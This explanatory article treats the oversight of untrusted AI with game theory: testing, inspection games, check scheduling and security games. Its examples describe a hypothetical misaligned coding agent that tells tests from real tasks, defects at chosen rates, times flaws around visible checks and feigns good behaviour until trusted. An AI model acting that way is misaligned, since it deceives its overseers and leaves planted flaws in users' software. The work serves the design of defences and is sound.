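# Game-theoretic models and adaptive macro-protocols for controlling untrusted AI

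## What does it mean to treat the oversight of an untrusted AI as a game?

An AI system is untrusted when its developers cannot rule out that it secretly pursues its own aims. Anyone who deploys such a system must decide what it may do and how much of its output to check. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. It suits these decisions because a system with hidden aims may adapt its behaviour to the checks. Economists and mathematicians have long analysed similar problems in tax auditing, arms control and environmental regulation, where an inspector with limited resources faces someone with a reason to break the rules.

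The overseer is the person or organisation that decides how to use and check an AI, and the agent is the AI under oversight. The agent's type is its hidden aims. In the simplest models, the agent is either aligned, meaning it shares the overseer's aims, or misaligned. The overseer's credence is the probability it assigns to the agent being misaligned.

A software company might give most of its programming to a capable AI agent. The code generally works, but the company can't rule out that the agent would plant a security hole if it expected nobody to notice, and the company has too few engineers to read all the code.

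The shortage of human reviewers is well documented. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer merged. By April 2026, about 90% of proposed changes were labeled as AI-authored. The volume of changes had grown 3.1 times, but the pool of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. AI developers are in a similar position. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026, and predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks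 from Automated AI Research*, found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had dropped by roughly half since early 2024 in a sample of open-source AI projects.

None of this shows that the code is bad. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later reversed, which they read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But engineers reverse a change when they notice a fault in it, so the share of reversed changes is of little use for detecting flaws that an agent has deliberately hidden.

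### Why a fixed failure rate misleads

Engineers estimate a machine's reliability by running a sample of units, counting the failures and projecting that rate onto the rest. This works because a part such as a ball bearing does not wear more slowly when someone is inspecting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes decision theory, which treats outcomes as "moves of nature", from game theory, which concerns outcomes that depend on how several agents reason about one another.

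*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stylised model of a coding assistant to show how much this distinction matters. On each input, the agent either complies by writing secure code or defects by writing vulnerable code. An aligned agent always complies. The company starts with a 50% credence that the agent is aligned. It runs the agent on 1,000 tests and uses it for 10,000 real tasks only if it sees no defection in testing.

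What should the company believe after a clean run? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the agent is misaligned divided by the probability that it is aligned, so a credence of 50% means odds of 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the agent is misaligned divided by its probability if the agent is aligned. Suppose that a misaligned agent defects at a fixed rate of 1%, as a faulty machine might. It then passes all the tests with probability 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004, while an aligned agent always passes. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.00004, and the company's credence that the agent is misaligned falls from one in two to less than one in 20,000.

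Now suppose a misaligned agent can choose its own defection rate *p* but cannot tell a test from a real task. It gains nothing if the company rejects it and one unit for every defection after deployment, so it maximises (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> × 10,000*p* by choosing *p* = 1/1,001, about a tenth of the rate in the machine model. Such an agent passes the tests 37% of the time. The same clean run now has a likelihood ratio of 0.37, which lowers the credence only to 27%. An agent that can recognise tests does better still by complying in all of them and defecting on every task afterwards. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so a clean run does not change the company's credence.

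| How a misaligned agent behaves | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Credence after a clean run | Expected vulnerable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects at a fixed 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.002 |
| Chooses its rate, cannot recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 5,000 |

The last column shows the average over both types, calculated before testing begins, with zero for any case where the company does not deploy. A clean run looks the same to the company in every row.

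Kovařík and colleagues point out that for the argument to hold, an AI only has to behave as if it reasoned strategically. It doesn't need desires or deep understanding. Their example is the Volkswagen diesel car, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode while they lasted. The car had no aims, but a regulator who assumed its emissions on the road would match its test results would have been just as wrong as if it had.

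### The treacherous turn

The informal version of this worry predates the models. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom imagines decades in which better driverless cars crash less and better military robots hit fewer bystanders. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in a closed environment, find it cooperative, and release it. Bostrom calls what follows the treacherous turn: an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to succeed. The safety record was accurate, but it came from a period when cooperation served the system's aims, whatever those were.

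Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, compare the problem to *King Lear*. Lear divides his kingdom according to how well each daughter declares her love. He gives everything to the two who flatter him, who later turn him out into a storm, and nothing to the one who answers plainly. In terms of Bayes' rule, Lear misjudged a likelihood ratio. The daughters all knew that they were being tested and what they stood to gain, so a false daughter was at least as likely as a true one to give a fine speech.

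Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether a model might perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He put the probability at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model trained with standard methods. He also gave reasons for doubt, including that such a plan may not help the model gain power and that the extra reasoning it requires could harm the model's performance in training.

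In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher points out that the treacherous turn undermines the natural reply to fears about advanced AI, which is to test a system many times in a realistic but closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. A system planning a treacherous turn would also behave well in the tests, so passing them would not show that it is safe. Danaher compares this reasoning to that of some defenders of theism, who deny that suffering which seems pointless probably is pointless. If no amount of good behaviour can count in an AI's favour, we lose a familiar way of learning from experience, and he argues that this may either discredit the warning about AI or strengthen it.

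A formal model allows a less absolute answer. In the table above, good behaviour is worth a great deal, something, or nothing to the agent, depending on what it can perceive and what it wants. Bostrom warns against reading his own idea too narrowly, because an AI might accept being shut down, or even malfunction in a reassuring way, if it expected its builders to place more trust in a successor with similar goals. For such an agent, the assumption that rejection is worth nothing would be false, so the 37% figure would be wrong too.

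### The elements of the game

In the technical sense, a game specifies the players, the actions open to each, what each knows when choosing, and the payoffs, which are numbers that express how each player values each outcome. Suppose the coding agent submits two changes overnight, one to the payment system and one to the login system, and the company has time to read only one before release. A misaligned agent hides a flaw in one of the changes, and the reviewer finds it if they read that change.

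| | Flaw in payments | Flaw in login |
|---|---|---|
| **Company reads payments** | company +1, agent −1 | company −1, agent +1 |
| **Company reads login** | company −1, agent +1 | company +1, agent −1 |

This is a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Real oversight is seldom exactly zero-sum, since reviewers' time costs the company money without benefiting the agent, and both sides may prefer that the product work. Modellers often assume it is anyway, because a policy that works against an opponent who wants only to do harm should also work against milder ones.

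No fixed plan works for either side. If the company always reads the payments code, the agent puts the flaw in the login code. The company then wants to read the login code, and the agent wants to move the flaw. Each side needs a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. If the company reads each change with probability one half, it catches the flaw half the time wherever the agent puts it. If it reads the payments code 70% of the time, the agent can put the flaw in the login code and face only a 30% chance of discovery. When both sides mix evenly, neither can do better by changing only its own plan, which is the condition that defines a Nash equilibrium. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies inspection games to AI oversight. These games add a cost of checking and let the agent choose to break no rule.

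The company does not know the agent's type, so it does not know whether there is a flaw to find. Game theorists model this by adding an imaginary first move in which chance picks the type and only the agent learns it. In this small game, even odds remain the best way to read, because they are best against a misaligned agent and an aligned one plants nothing. But the uncertainty affects how much reading is worth paying for. If the company believes there is a 2% chance that the agent is misaligned, the chance of shipping a planted flaw on a given night is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, and the company can weigh the cost of a second reviewer against that figure.

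The agent also lacks information, since it does not know which change the reviewer will open. A group of situations that a player cannot tell apart is called an information set. In the testing model, the difference between 1.8 and 5,000 vulnerable outputs comes entirely from whether tests and real tasks are in the same information set for the agent.

Timing is the remaining element. Under commitment, which economists also call leadership or a Stackelberg game, one side fixes its policy in advance and the other responds to it. The company could commit by having its release software randomly pick which change to read. Publishing the odds would not hurt the company in this game, but it would lose everything if it revealed which change had been picked. Commitment is not always in an enforcer's interest, as Leshem and Tabbach show in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*.

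Published models of AI oversight define these elements differently. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent decides at each step whether to act or ask, while a human decides whether to step in, and the human's decision takes effect only if the agent has asked. This setup is suited to studying what would make an agent defer willingly, but an overseer who distrusts the agent needs checks that work even when the agent doesn't ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives both sides private knowledge. The human knows which outcomes are valuable, the AI knows how its observations arise, and each updates its beliefs about the other during play. In that paper, a player's "type" includes anything it privately knows, not just hidden aims.

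### Micro-protocols and macro-protocols

The two-change game lasts one night. A company that uses the same agent for a year must also decide how to change its handling of the agent as it gains experience.

A micro-protocol is the set of rules for what the agent may do on one task and what someone checks. The company might have two. In a cautious mode, the agent works on an isolated copy of the code, submits small changes, and waits for an engineer to read every line. In a useful mode, which is more productive but less safe, the agent merges routine changes itself and engineers read one in ten of them afterwards.

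A macro-protocol is a rule for choosing the micro-protocol for the next task based on what the overseer has observed so far. Formally, it is a function that maps every possible record *h* of past tasks, including the mode used and the check results for each task, to a mode or to a probability for each mode. One example starts in the cautious mode, switches to the useful mode after 200 clean changes, and returns permanently to the cautious mode if a reviewer finds a flaw that looks deliberate. Another updates the credence by Bayes' rule after each task and permits the useful mode only while the credence is below a threshold.

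Companies change modes without any such rule. Under pressure from the volume of work, the firm that He and colleagues studied moved much of its checking from people to automated reviewers, and late in the study period it began approving some changes automatically. A macro-protocol would have made this shift depend on evidence about the agent.

The two decisions affect each other. An overseer in the useful mode reads less code and so gathers less evidence, which means it learns more slowly whether that mode is still justified. The agent may also respond to the macro-protocol, just as it responds to a single check. A misaligned agent that knows or guesses the rule about 200 clean changes has a good reason to supply them. Clean changes are then almost as probable from a misaligned agent as from an aligned one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the company should change its credence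 very little when the two-hundredth arrives. The question of a treacherous turn becomes whether a misaligned agent would gain by behaving well until it satisfies this particular rule.

### What a solved game delivers

Solving a game means working out which outcomes will occur, given assumptions about the players. For an overseer, the useful result is a policy with a guarantee. In the two-change game, the policy is to pick one of the two changes at random, with equal probability, and read it. The guarantee is that a planted flaw gets through at most half the time, however clever the agent is.

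The guarantee holds only if the game describes the real situation accurately, and mathematics alone cannot show that it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all the hard work often lies in constructing a game that captures the relevant features of a real situation. This game assumes that the agent cannot predict the random draw and that a reviewer who opens the flawed change always recognises the flaw. If reviewers miss 40% of the flaws in the changes they open, the chance of catching one falls from 50% to 30%. The company would have to measure its own miss rate, for instance by planting harmless flaws and counting how many its reviewers find.

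Kovařík and colleagues warn that a result about a model may not hold in the world, and they use their own model as the example. When the agent cannot recognise tests, ten times as many tests cut the expected number of vulnerable outputs from a misaligned agent that slips through from about ten to about one. This suggests that enough testing could make the harm as small as anyone likes, but only if the tests register every harmful action the agent can take. Otherwise, the agent can take an unregistered harmful action in every test and still pass. More testing can also fail to help if a few real tasks carry an unmistakable sign that they are real. A misaligned agent may then do best to comply whenever it is unsure and defect only when it sees the sign, in which case it passes any number of tests.

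## How should scarce checks be spread, and does announcing the rule help?

In inspection games, unlike in the two-change game, each check lowers the inspector's payoff, and the agent can decide that a violation is not worth the risk. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes a leading application, the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency cannot check everywhere, so it aims to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

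### The check rate that deters

Suppose the agent gains *b* from a violation that the overseer misses and loses *c* from one that the overseer catches. Complying is worth zero. If the overseer checks a fraction *q* of tasks and every check finds whatever is there, a violation is worth (1 − *q*)*b* − *qc* to the agent. This is zero or less when

*q* ≥ *b* / (*b* + *c*)

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, the threshold is 10%. The overseer can leave 90% of tasks unread and still deter the agent, because a 10% chance of losing 9 offsets a 90% chance of gaining 1.

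Reviewers sometimes miss violations. If a check catches a violation with probability *d*, the chance of catching it falls to *qd* and the required check rate rises to *b* / (*d*(*b* + *c*)). If reviewers miss 40% of flaws, *d* = 0.6 and the threshold in the example rises from 10% to about 17%. That rate is feasible, but the formula can also give a rate above 100%. If the agent gains 1 and stands to lose only 0.5, the required rate is 111%, so these reviewers could not deter it even by checking every task.

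*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit and 68.6% over three annual audits. The paper recommends better detection and better-targeted checks over more auditors. But the three-year figure applies only if the fault stays in place. An agent that does its harm in a single task and leaves no trace has only one 32% chance of being caught. Repeated audits also help less than calculated if the auditor overlooks the same kind of fault each time.

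It is less obvious what an AI loses when the overseer catches it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* starts from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime as a calculation of gains and risks, but in the paper a penalty is only a training signal that makes a behaviour less probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. A deployed agent with aims of its own would lose whatever future opportunities the overseer takes away by restricting or replacing it. An agent that expects a newer model to replace it next month has little to lose, so *c* is close to zero and the required check rate is close to 100% even with perfect reviewers.

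The agent may also keep its gain after the overseer catches it. In the same paper's model, the "solver", an AI that answers questions or writes code, benefits from a bad answer whether or not the "auditor" examines it. Deterrence then requires *q* ≥ *b* / (*dc*), and it fails once the gain *b* exceeds *dc*. This matters for the useful mode because a security hole in merged code may already have served its purpose when a reviewer finds it.

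Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, consider an overseer who cannot punish the AI or restrict its options. The overseer can only simulate the task and keep the AI from knowing whether it faces a simulation or the real thing. By committing to a testing scheme, the overseer can screen out a misaligned AI during the tests and discipline its behaviour in deployment, since the AI cannot rule out that a real task is another test. With enough tests, the overseer can make either effect as strong as it wants. As in the coding-assistant model, the approach depends on the AI being unable to recognise tests.

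### What commitment is worth

The overseer also has to weigh checks against the harm they prevent. Suppose each check lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, each undetected violation lowers it by 100, and a check always catches a violation and averts the harm.

| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer checks** | overseer −1, agent 0 | overseer −1, agent −9 |
| **Overseer does not check** | overseer 0, agent 0 | overseer −100, agent +1 |

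When neither side can commit, the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each side makes the other indifferent between its two options. If the agent always complied, the overseer would save money by never checking, and the agent would then do better to violate. If the agent always violated, the overseer would always check, and the agent would then do better to comply. In equilibrium, the overseer checks 10% of the time, as before. The agent violates 1% of the time, because at that rate an unchecked task carries an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1, the cost of a check. The overseer's expected cost per task is 0.1 for checks plus 0.9 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.9 for missed violations, a total of 1.

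If the overseer can commit in advance to checking slightly more than 10% of tasks, and the agent knows this, the agent's best reply is to comply every time. The checks are then the overseer's only source of loss, so its expected loss drops to about 0.1.

The overseer checks at almost the same rate with or without commitment. Without commitment, its only reason to check is that the agent occasionally violates, and those violations account for nine-tenths of its loss. A committed overseer checks without needing that incentive. Commitment helps here because both sides are better off if the agent complies than if the overseer catches it violating. In a zero-sum game it would not help, because an announced mixed strategy does exactly as well as an unannounced one.

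Commitment also changes the effect of heavier penalties:

| | Check rate | Violation rate | Overseer's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, agent loses 9 | 10% | 1% | 1 |
| No commitment, agent loses 99 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Commitment, agent loses 9 | just over 10% | 0 | about 0.1 |
| Commitment, agent loses 99 | just over 1% | 0 | about 0.01 |

Without commitment, making the penalty eleven times as large gains the overseer nothing. The overseer checks less until violating is again just worth the risk, and the violation rate stays the same because it depends only on the overseer's costs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* finds the same pattern when training an AI auditor alongside the AI it checks, called the solver. Stronger penalties deter the solver but also weaken the auditor's incentive to audit. The paper proposes adjusting the rewards of both throughout training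 to keep them near a state in which the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely needs to step in. On programming benchmarks, this cut the rate of false solutions from a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, by as much as 52%. The experiment concerned wrong answers that ordinary training had encouraged, so it is weak evidence about agents with hidden aims.

An overseer who commits to a checking rule can check less often if the stakes are larger. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) proves a version of this result for payments instead of penalties. A principal who commits to random inspection can get arbitrarily close to the outcome it would get if inspection were free, by inspecting less and less often and paying more and more for inspected work. But the largest possible payment then tends to infinity while the chance of receiving any payment tends to zero. No real budget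 allows this, and even a slightly risk-averse agent would refuse the contract. Penalties are also limited, because an overseer cannot take away more than the agent values.

Committing to a strategy first can also help in games other than inspection. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives an example in which one of the leader's two options is better whatever the follower does. In simultaneous play, the leader picks that option and gets 1. Committing to the worse option changes the follower's reply and gets the leader 2, and committing to an even mixture of the two gets it 2.5. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) states that in two-player games, the leader's highest payoff from committing is at least as high as its best payoff in simultaneous play, even if the players in the simultaneous game can coordinate through a shared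 random signal.

These results depend on what the agent does when it is indifferent. At a checking rate of exactly 10%, complying and violating are worth the same to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that compliance is the only consistent outcome at that point, because otherwise the inspector could secure it by raising the rate by an arbitrarily small amount. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) cautiously assumes that the agents settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. An overseer of an untrusted AI has good reason to be cautious too and check at, say, 12%, since its estimates of *b* and *c* will also be rough.

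The calculations so far assume that the agent would violate if it benefited from doing so. Suppose instead that the overseer has a credence of 5% that the agent is misaligned, and consider a single task. Without commitment, a misaligned agent violates 20% of the time, which keeps the overall violation rate at 1% and the overseer's expected loss at 1. If the credence is only 0.5%, the overseer does not check, a misaligned agent always violates, and the expected loss is 0.5. Committing to the 10% checking rate reduces the expected loss to about 0.1 in both cases. Commitment is worthwhile whenever the credence exceeds 0.1%, so even an overseer who thinks misalignment very unlikely can benefit from a binding rule.

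### When the commitment is not credible or not visible

Once the agent has decided to comply, checking it uses resources without catching any violations. Von Stengel notes that the inspector therefore needs commitment power, because otherwise it would respond to compliance by not inspecting. An agent that foresees this will not treat the announcement as binding, and the game is again one in which both sides choose simultaneously. Checking can also decline without anyone deciding to break the rule. At the company that He and colleagues followed, human review declined as the volume of work grew.

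Von Stengel describes the inspector as spinning a roulette wheel with verifiable odds. A software company could do the equivalent by having its release software draw changes at random, provided the software also blocks each chosen change until a reviewer approves it. Managers could still override such a system, but they would have to do so openly.

The agent must also know the rule. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) accept that an attacker will seldom see the whole of an auditing policy but can often learn parts of it, such as which samples tend to get a second look. They argue that assuming the attacker observes the policy is conservative, because a policy that still works when some of it leaks should also work when less does.

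That is right for a guarantee that does not rely on deterrence, such as the one in the two-change game, which holds whatever the agent believes. Deterrence, however, depends on the agent's beliefs. If the overseer checks 10% of tasks but the agent thinks the rate is 5%, the agent expects to gain from violating. The overseer's expected loss is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 100, or 90.1 per task, for as long as the mistake lasts. Keeping the overall rate secret can therefore lead to large losses.

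An announcement alone may not keep agents believing that they risk being caught. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models large populations of AI agents, points out that agents who see others break rules without consequence would lower their estimate of the risk. Deterrence then weakens unless agents sometimes see violations actually being caught. A policy that deters perfectly produces no violations to catch, so an overseer may need another way to show that its checks work, such as publishing how often its reviewers find flaws that it planted.

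### Spending a fixed number of checks over time

Reviewers usually have a fixed amount of time, so the overseer must also decide when to use it. Dresher (1962) posed this problem at the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. His inspector may examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic signals under a nuclear test ban, within a fixed period.

The smallest version has two nights and one check. The agent may commit one violation, and it can see whether the company has used its check. The company gets +1 if it catches a violation, −1 if it misses one and 0 if none occurs, and the agent gets the opposite. The way to solve the game is to work backwards from the second night. If the company has already spent its check, the agent violates safely and the company gets −1. If it still has the check, it will use it, so the agent complies and the company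 gets 0. Those two results fill in the left-hand column for the first night:

| First night | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Company checks** | −1 | +1 |
| **Company waits** | 0 | −1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the company checks on the first night. Its expected payoff is −*p* if the agent complies that night and *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, if the agent violates. The best *p* makes these equal:

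−*p* = 2*p* − 1, so *p* = 1/3

The company checks on the first night with probability 1/3, and the value of the game is −1/3. It usually saves the check because using it on the first night would leave the second unprotected.

The company loses on average only because the agent sees the check happen. If the agent could not tell whether the company had used its check, the company could check on either night with equal probability. The agent would then face an even chance of discovery on both nights, and a violation would be worth nothing to it on average. The value to the company would rise from −1/3 to 0. This is one of Avenhaus and Krieger's basic distinctions. An operator can time its actions around inspectors who visit a site, but not around remote surveillance that it cannot observe.

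The same backward reasoning solves longer games, because each night leads to a smaller version of the same game. Von Stengel gives an explicit formula. With *n* nights, *m* checks and the payoffs above, the value for a single intended violation is

−C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* nights out of *n*. The first-night column below is the best policy against an agent that sees past checks.

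| Nights | Checks | Chance of checking on the first night | Value if the agent sees past checks | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% | −0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | −0.82 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 3 | 26% | −0.48 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 5 | 40% | −0.20 | 0 |

Hiding past checks helps a company little if it has one check for ten nights, since the agent will probably succeed anyway. It helps much more if the company can check half the nights.

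Von Stengel's model also allows several violations with different rewards. An inspector who skips a night does not know whether a violation took place. Von Stengel proves that the inspector's best policy does not depend on this, provided the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the agent would have gained from it. No other form of penalty in his model has this property. An overseer of AI would find it hard to make penalties proportional, because removing an agent from service is the same penalty whether its flaw was trivial or serious.

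Commitment helps here too, up to a point. When a caught violation is bad for both sides and the inspector commits to its random schedule, the other side complies as long as any checks remain. Once the checks run out, it violates every remaining night, up to the number of violations it intended. If an overseer visibly uses its last check on Wednesday, the agent knows it can violate safely on Thursday. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall inspection frequency, using a public random device, instead of a fixed number of inspections. The number of checks would then vary from week to week, but the agent would never know that none were left.

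### False alarms

In all these games, an alarm means that a violation has occurred. Real reviewers also object to innocent work, and a careless mistake can look like a planted flaw. Inspection then becomes a hypothesis test, a statistical method for deciding between two explanations of some data. The overseer can wrongly raise an alarm about an agent that complied or fail to raise one about an agent that did not. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) point out in *Inspection games* that, unlike in ordinary statistics, someone who wants to hide a violation can manipulate the data.

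False alarms weaken deterrence because they make compliance less rewarding. Let *D* be the probability of an alarm when the agent violates and *α* the probability of an alarm when it complies. If an alarm costs the agent *c* in either case, the agent complies when

(1 − *D*)*b* ≤ (*D* − *α*)*c*

Deterrence depends on the gap between *D* and *α*. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, an overseer that never raises a false alarm needs *D* = 10%, but one with *α* = 10% needs *D* = 19%. A reviewer who objects to 30% of good and bad changes alike gives the agent no reason to avoid violations. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) derive a similar condition for an inspector who announces a test procedure in advance. They assume that a false alarm harms the inspected party less than a justified one, which reduces but does not eliminate the effect of false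 alarms on deterrence.

Their analysis splits the overseer's problem into two parts. The first is to find the best test for a given false-alarm rate, meaning the one that misses the fewest violations when the agent picks the violation that is hardest to detect. This requires no knowledge of anyone's payoffs, which helps because Avenhaus and Okada say that in many practical cases it is impossible to estimate even their ranges. The second is to choose the false-alarm rate, which requires knowing only two ratios of the agent's payoffs.

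When time matters, two waiting times replace the two error rates: the average number of steps before an alarm when the agent complies, and the average number when it violates. If the chance of an alarm is constant at each step, these are 1/*α* and 1/*D*. A reviewer who flags 1% of good tasks and 20% of bad ones will raise a false alarm about once every 100 tasks when the agent complies, and will take five tasks on average to notice an agent that violates every time.

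For the same reason, a detection rate on its own is a poor measure of an oversight system. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) criticises the US practice of grading arms-control verification by the probability of detection alone. A government could get a perfect score by declaring a violation every time, however weak the evidence.

O'Neill's main result, which is less intuitive, is that a better system can leave the overseer less certain that an alarm indicates a violation. Suppose that under a weak system the agent violates on 20% of tasks, and that an alarm is 30 times as probable after a violation as after compliance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm indicates a violation is 88%. The overseer then improves the system so that the likelihood ratio rises to 80, and in response the agent violates on only 2% of tasks. The probability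 that an alarm indicates a violation falls to 62%. The likelihood ratio is higher, but the agent violates so much less often that a larger share of alarms are false. An overseer who judged its checks by how conclusive the alarms were would go back to the weaker system.

False alarms also use up reviewers' time. Suppose an automated monitor screens 1,000 changes a day and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, while people have time to examine 20 flags. The monitor raises about 50 false flags a day, so a flagged violation has only about a 40% chance of being reviewed. If the false-flag rate fell to 2%, people could examine nearly all the flags. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator in this position. It finds that a partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence, and that when human review is scarce,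 the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

### Spreading checks over unequal tasks

In the models so far, every violation does the same amount of harm. In practice, the harm usually depends on the task, and a flaw in the payment system may be much worse than one in an internal report. Security games account for such differences. In these games, a defender with fewer resources than targets commits to a random plan for covering the targets, and an attacker studies the plan and strikes the target that suits it best. Police and air marshals in the United States have used such models to schedule patrols.

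Suppose the overseer can check one of two tasks. An undetected flaw would cost 10 in the first and 4 in the second, and a check always catches it. If the overseer always checks the first task, the agent attacks the second and the loss is 4. If it chooses with equal probability, the agent attacks the first and the expected loss is 5. The best plan leaves the agent indifferent. If *x* is the probability of checking the first task, then

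10(1 − *x*) = 4*x*, so *x* = 5/7

The expected loss is 10 × 2/7, or about 2.86, whichever task the agent attacks. The more valuable task gets more checks, but the less valuable one still needs some.

Small tasks can sometimes go unchecked. Suppose a flaw in a third task would cause a loss of 2. The agent can cause an expected loss of 2.86 elsewhere, so it has no reason to attack the third task even if nobody checks it. If the overseer gains a second check, the best plan checks the three tasks with probabilities of about 88%, 71% and 41%, and the expected loss falls to 1.18. For long lists of tasks with scheduling constraints, overseers need algorithms to find the best plan.

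The quality of the checks also affects how to spread them. If reviewers miss 40% of flaws, checking the first of the two original tasks every time still leaves an expected loss of 10 × 0.4 = 4 there, the same as leaving the second task unchecked. The best plan is then to always check the first task, and randomising would increase the expected loss. Better reviewers would therefore catch more flaws in the first task and also free some checks for the second.

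Kim and colleagues propose using security games in AI safety at three stages. During training, auditors would use them to decide which human feedback to recheck, because a small amount of corrupted feedback can change a model's behaviour. Before release, an evaluating organisation would use them to divide its reviewers among fields. For example, coding errors may be frequent but fairly minor, while medical errors may be rarer but far more harmful. In deployment, a company would use them to assign AI models to tasks, assuming that failures will occur where the weakest models work. The paper reports no experiments, and it focuses more on the people and institutions around an AI than on the AI as an adversary. In the deployment game, the attacker is either someone sending malicious inputs or worst-case bad luck. The mathematics would be the same if the attacker were the AI itself.

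Kim and colleagues acknowledge difficulties, starting with estimating the payoffs. An airport can list its terminals and reasonably estimate the damage from an attack on each, but an overseer of AI must estimate the harm from each kind of flaw, including rare and extreme harm. Mistakes in these estimates lead to larger losses. If a flaw in the second task would cause a loss of 8 instead of the assumed 4, the plan with *x* = 5/7 has an expected loss of 5.71, compared with 4.44 for the right plan.

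It is also unclear what should count as a single target, because AI tasks are open-ended and many are made up of steps whose risks depend on one another. The standard model also assumes that the attacker strikes only once. This fits concentrated harm, done by one or a few acts, better than diffuse harm, which builds up over many small ones. The third task in the example above was safe to ignore only because the agent could attack only one task. An agent that could plant a flaw in every task at once would attack any task the overseer left unchecked.

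The defender's resources also vary, since human experts, weaker AI models and automated tests each make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues say that no common framework yet represents all these resources in one game. They also expect that live deployment may require game models with several stages, because the overseer often does not know at first how each AI model fails and has to find out while assigning it work.

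## How is the best oversight policy computed?

The games so far were small enough to solve by hand, but a game with dozens of overseer policies and dozens of agent strategies needs a computer. The computation usually starts from a finite list of policies for the overseer, a finite list of strategies for the agent, and a number for the outcome of each pairing.

### Zero-sum games as linear programs

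Suppose the software company has one day of reviewers' time before each release. It can spend the day mostly on the payments code, mostly on the login code, or on a quick sweep of everything. A misaligned agent hides a flaw in one of the two parts. The company runs trials with flaws it planted itself to estimate how often each policy would catch the agent's flaw.

| | Flaw in payments | Flaw in login |
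|---|---|---|
| **Focus on payments** | 90% | 30% |
| **Focus on login** | 10% | 70% |
| **Quick sweep** | 40% | 40% |

The company wants a high catch rate and the agent wants a low one, so the game is zero-sum. Let *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> be the probabilities of the three policies, from top to bottom. The company looks for the highest catch rate *v* that it can guarantee wherever the agent puts the flaw:

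maximise *v*, subject to

0.9*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.1*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.4*x*<sub>3</sub> ≥ *v* (flaw in payments)

0.3*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.7*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.4*x*<sub>3</sub> ≥ *v* (flaw in login)

*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> = 1, with none of them negative

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Each policy on the menu adds a variable and each agent strategy adds a constraint. Standard software solves linear programs with many thousands of variables and constraints.

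In the solution, the company focuses on payments half the time and on login half the time, which guarantees a 50% catch rate. It never uses the sweep, even though the sweep has the highest worst-case catch rate of any single policy.

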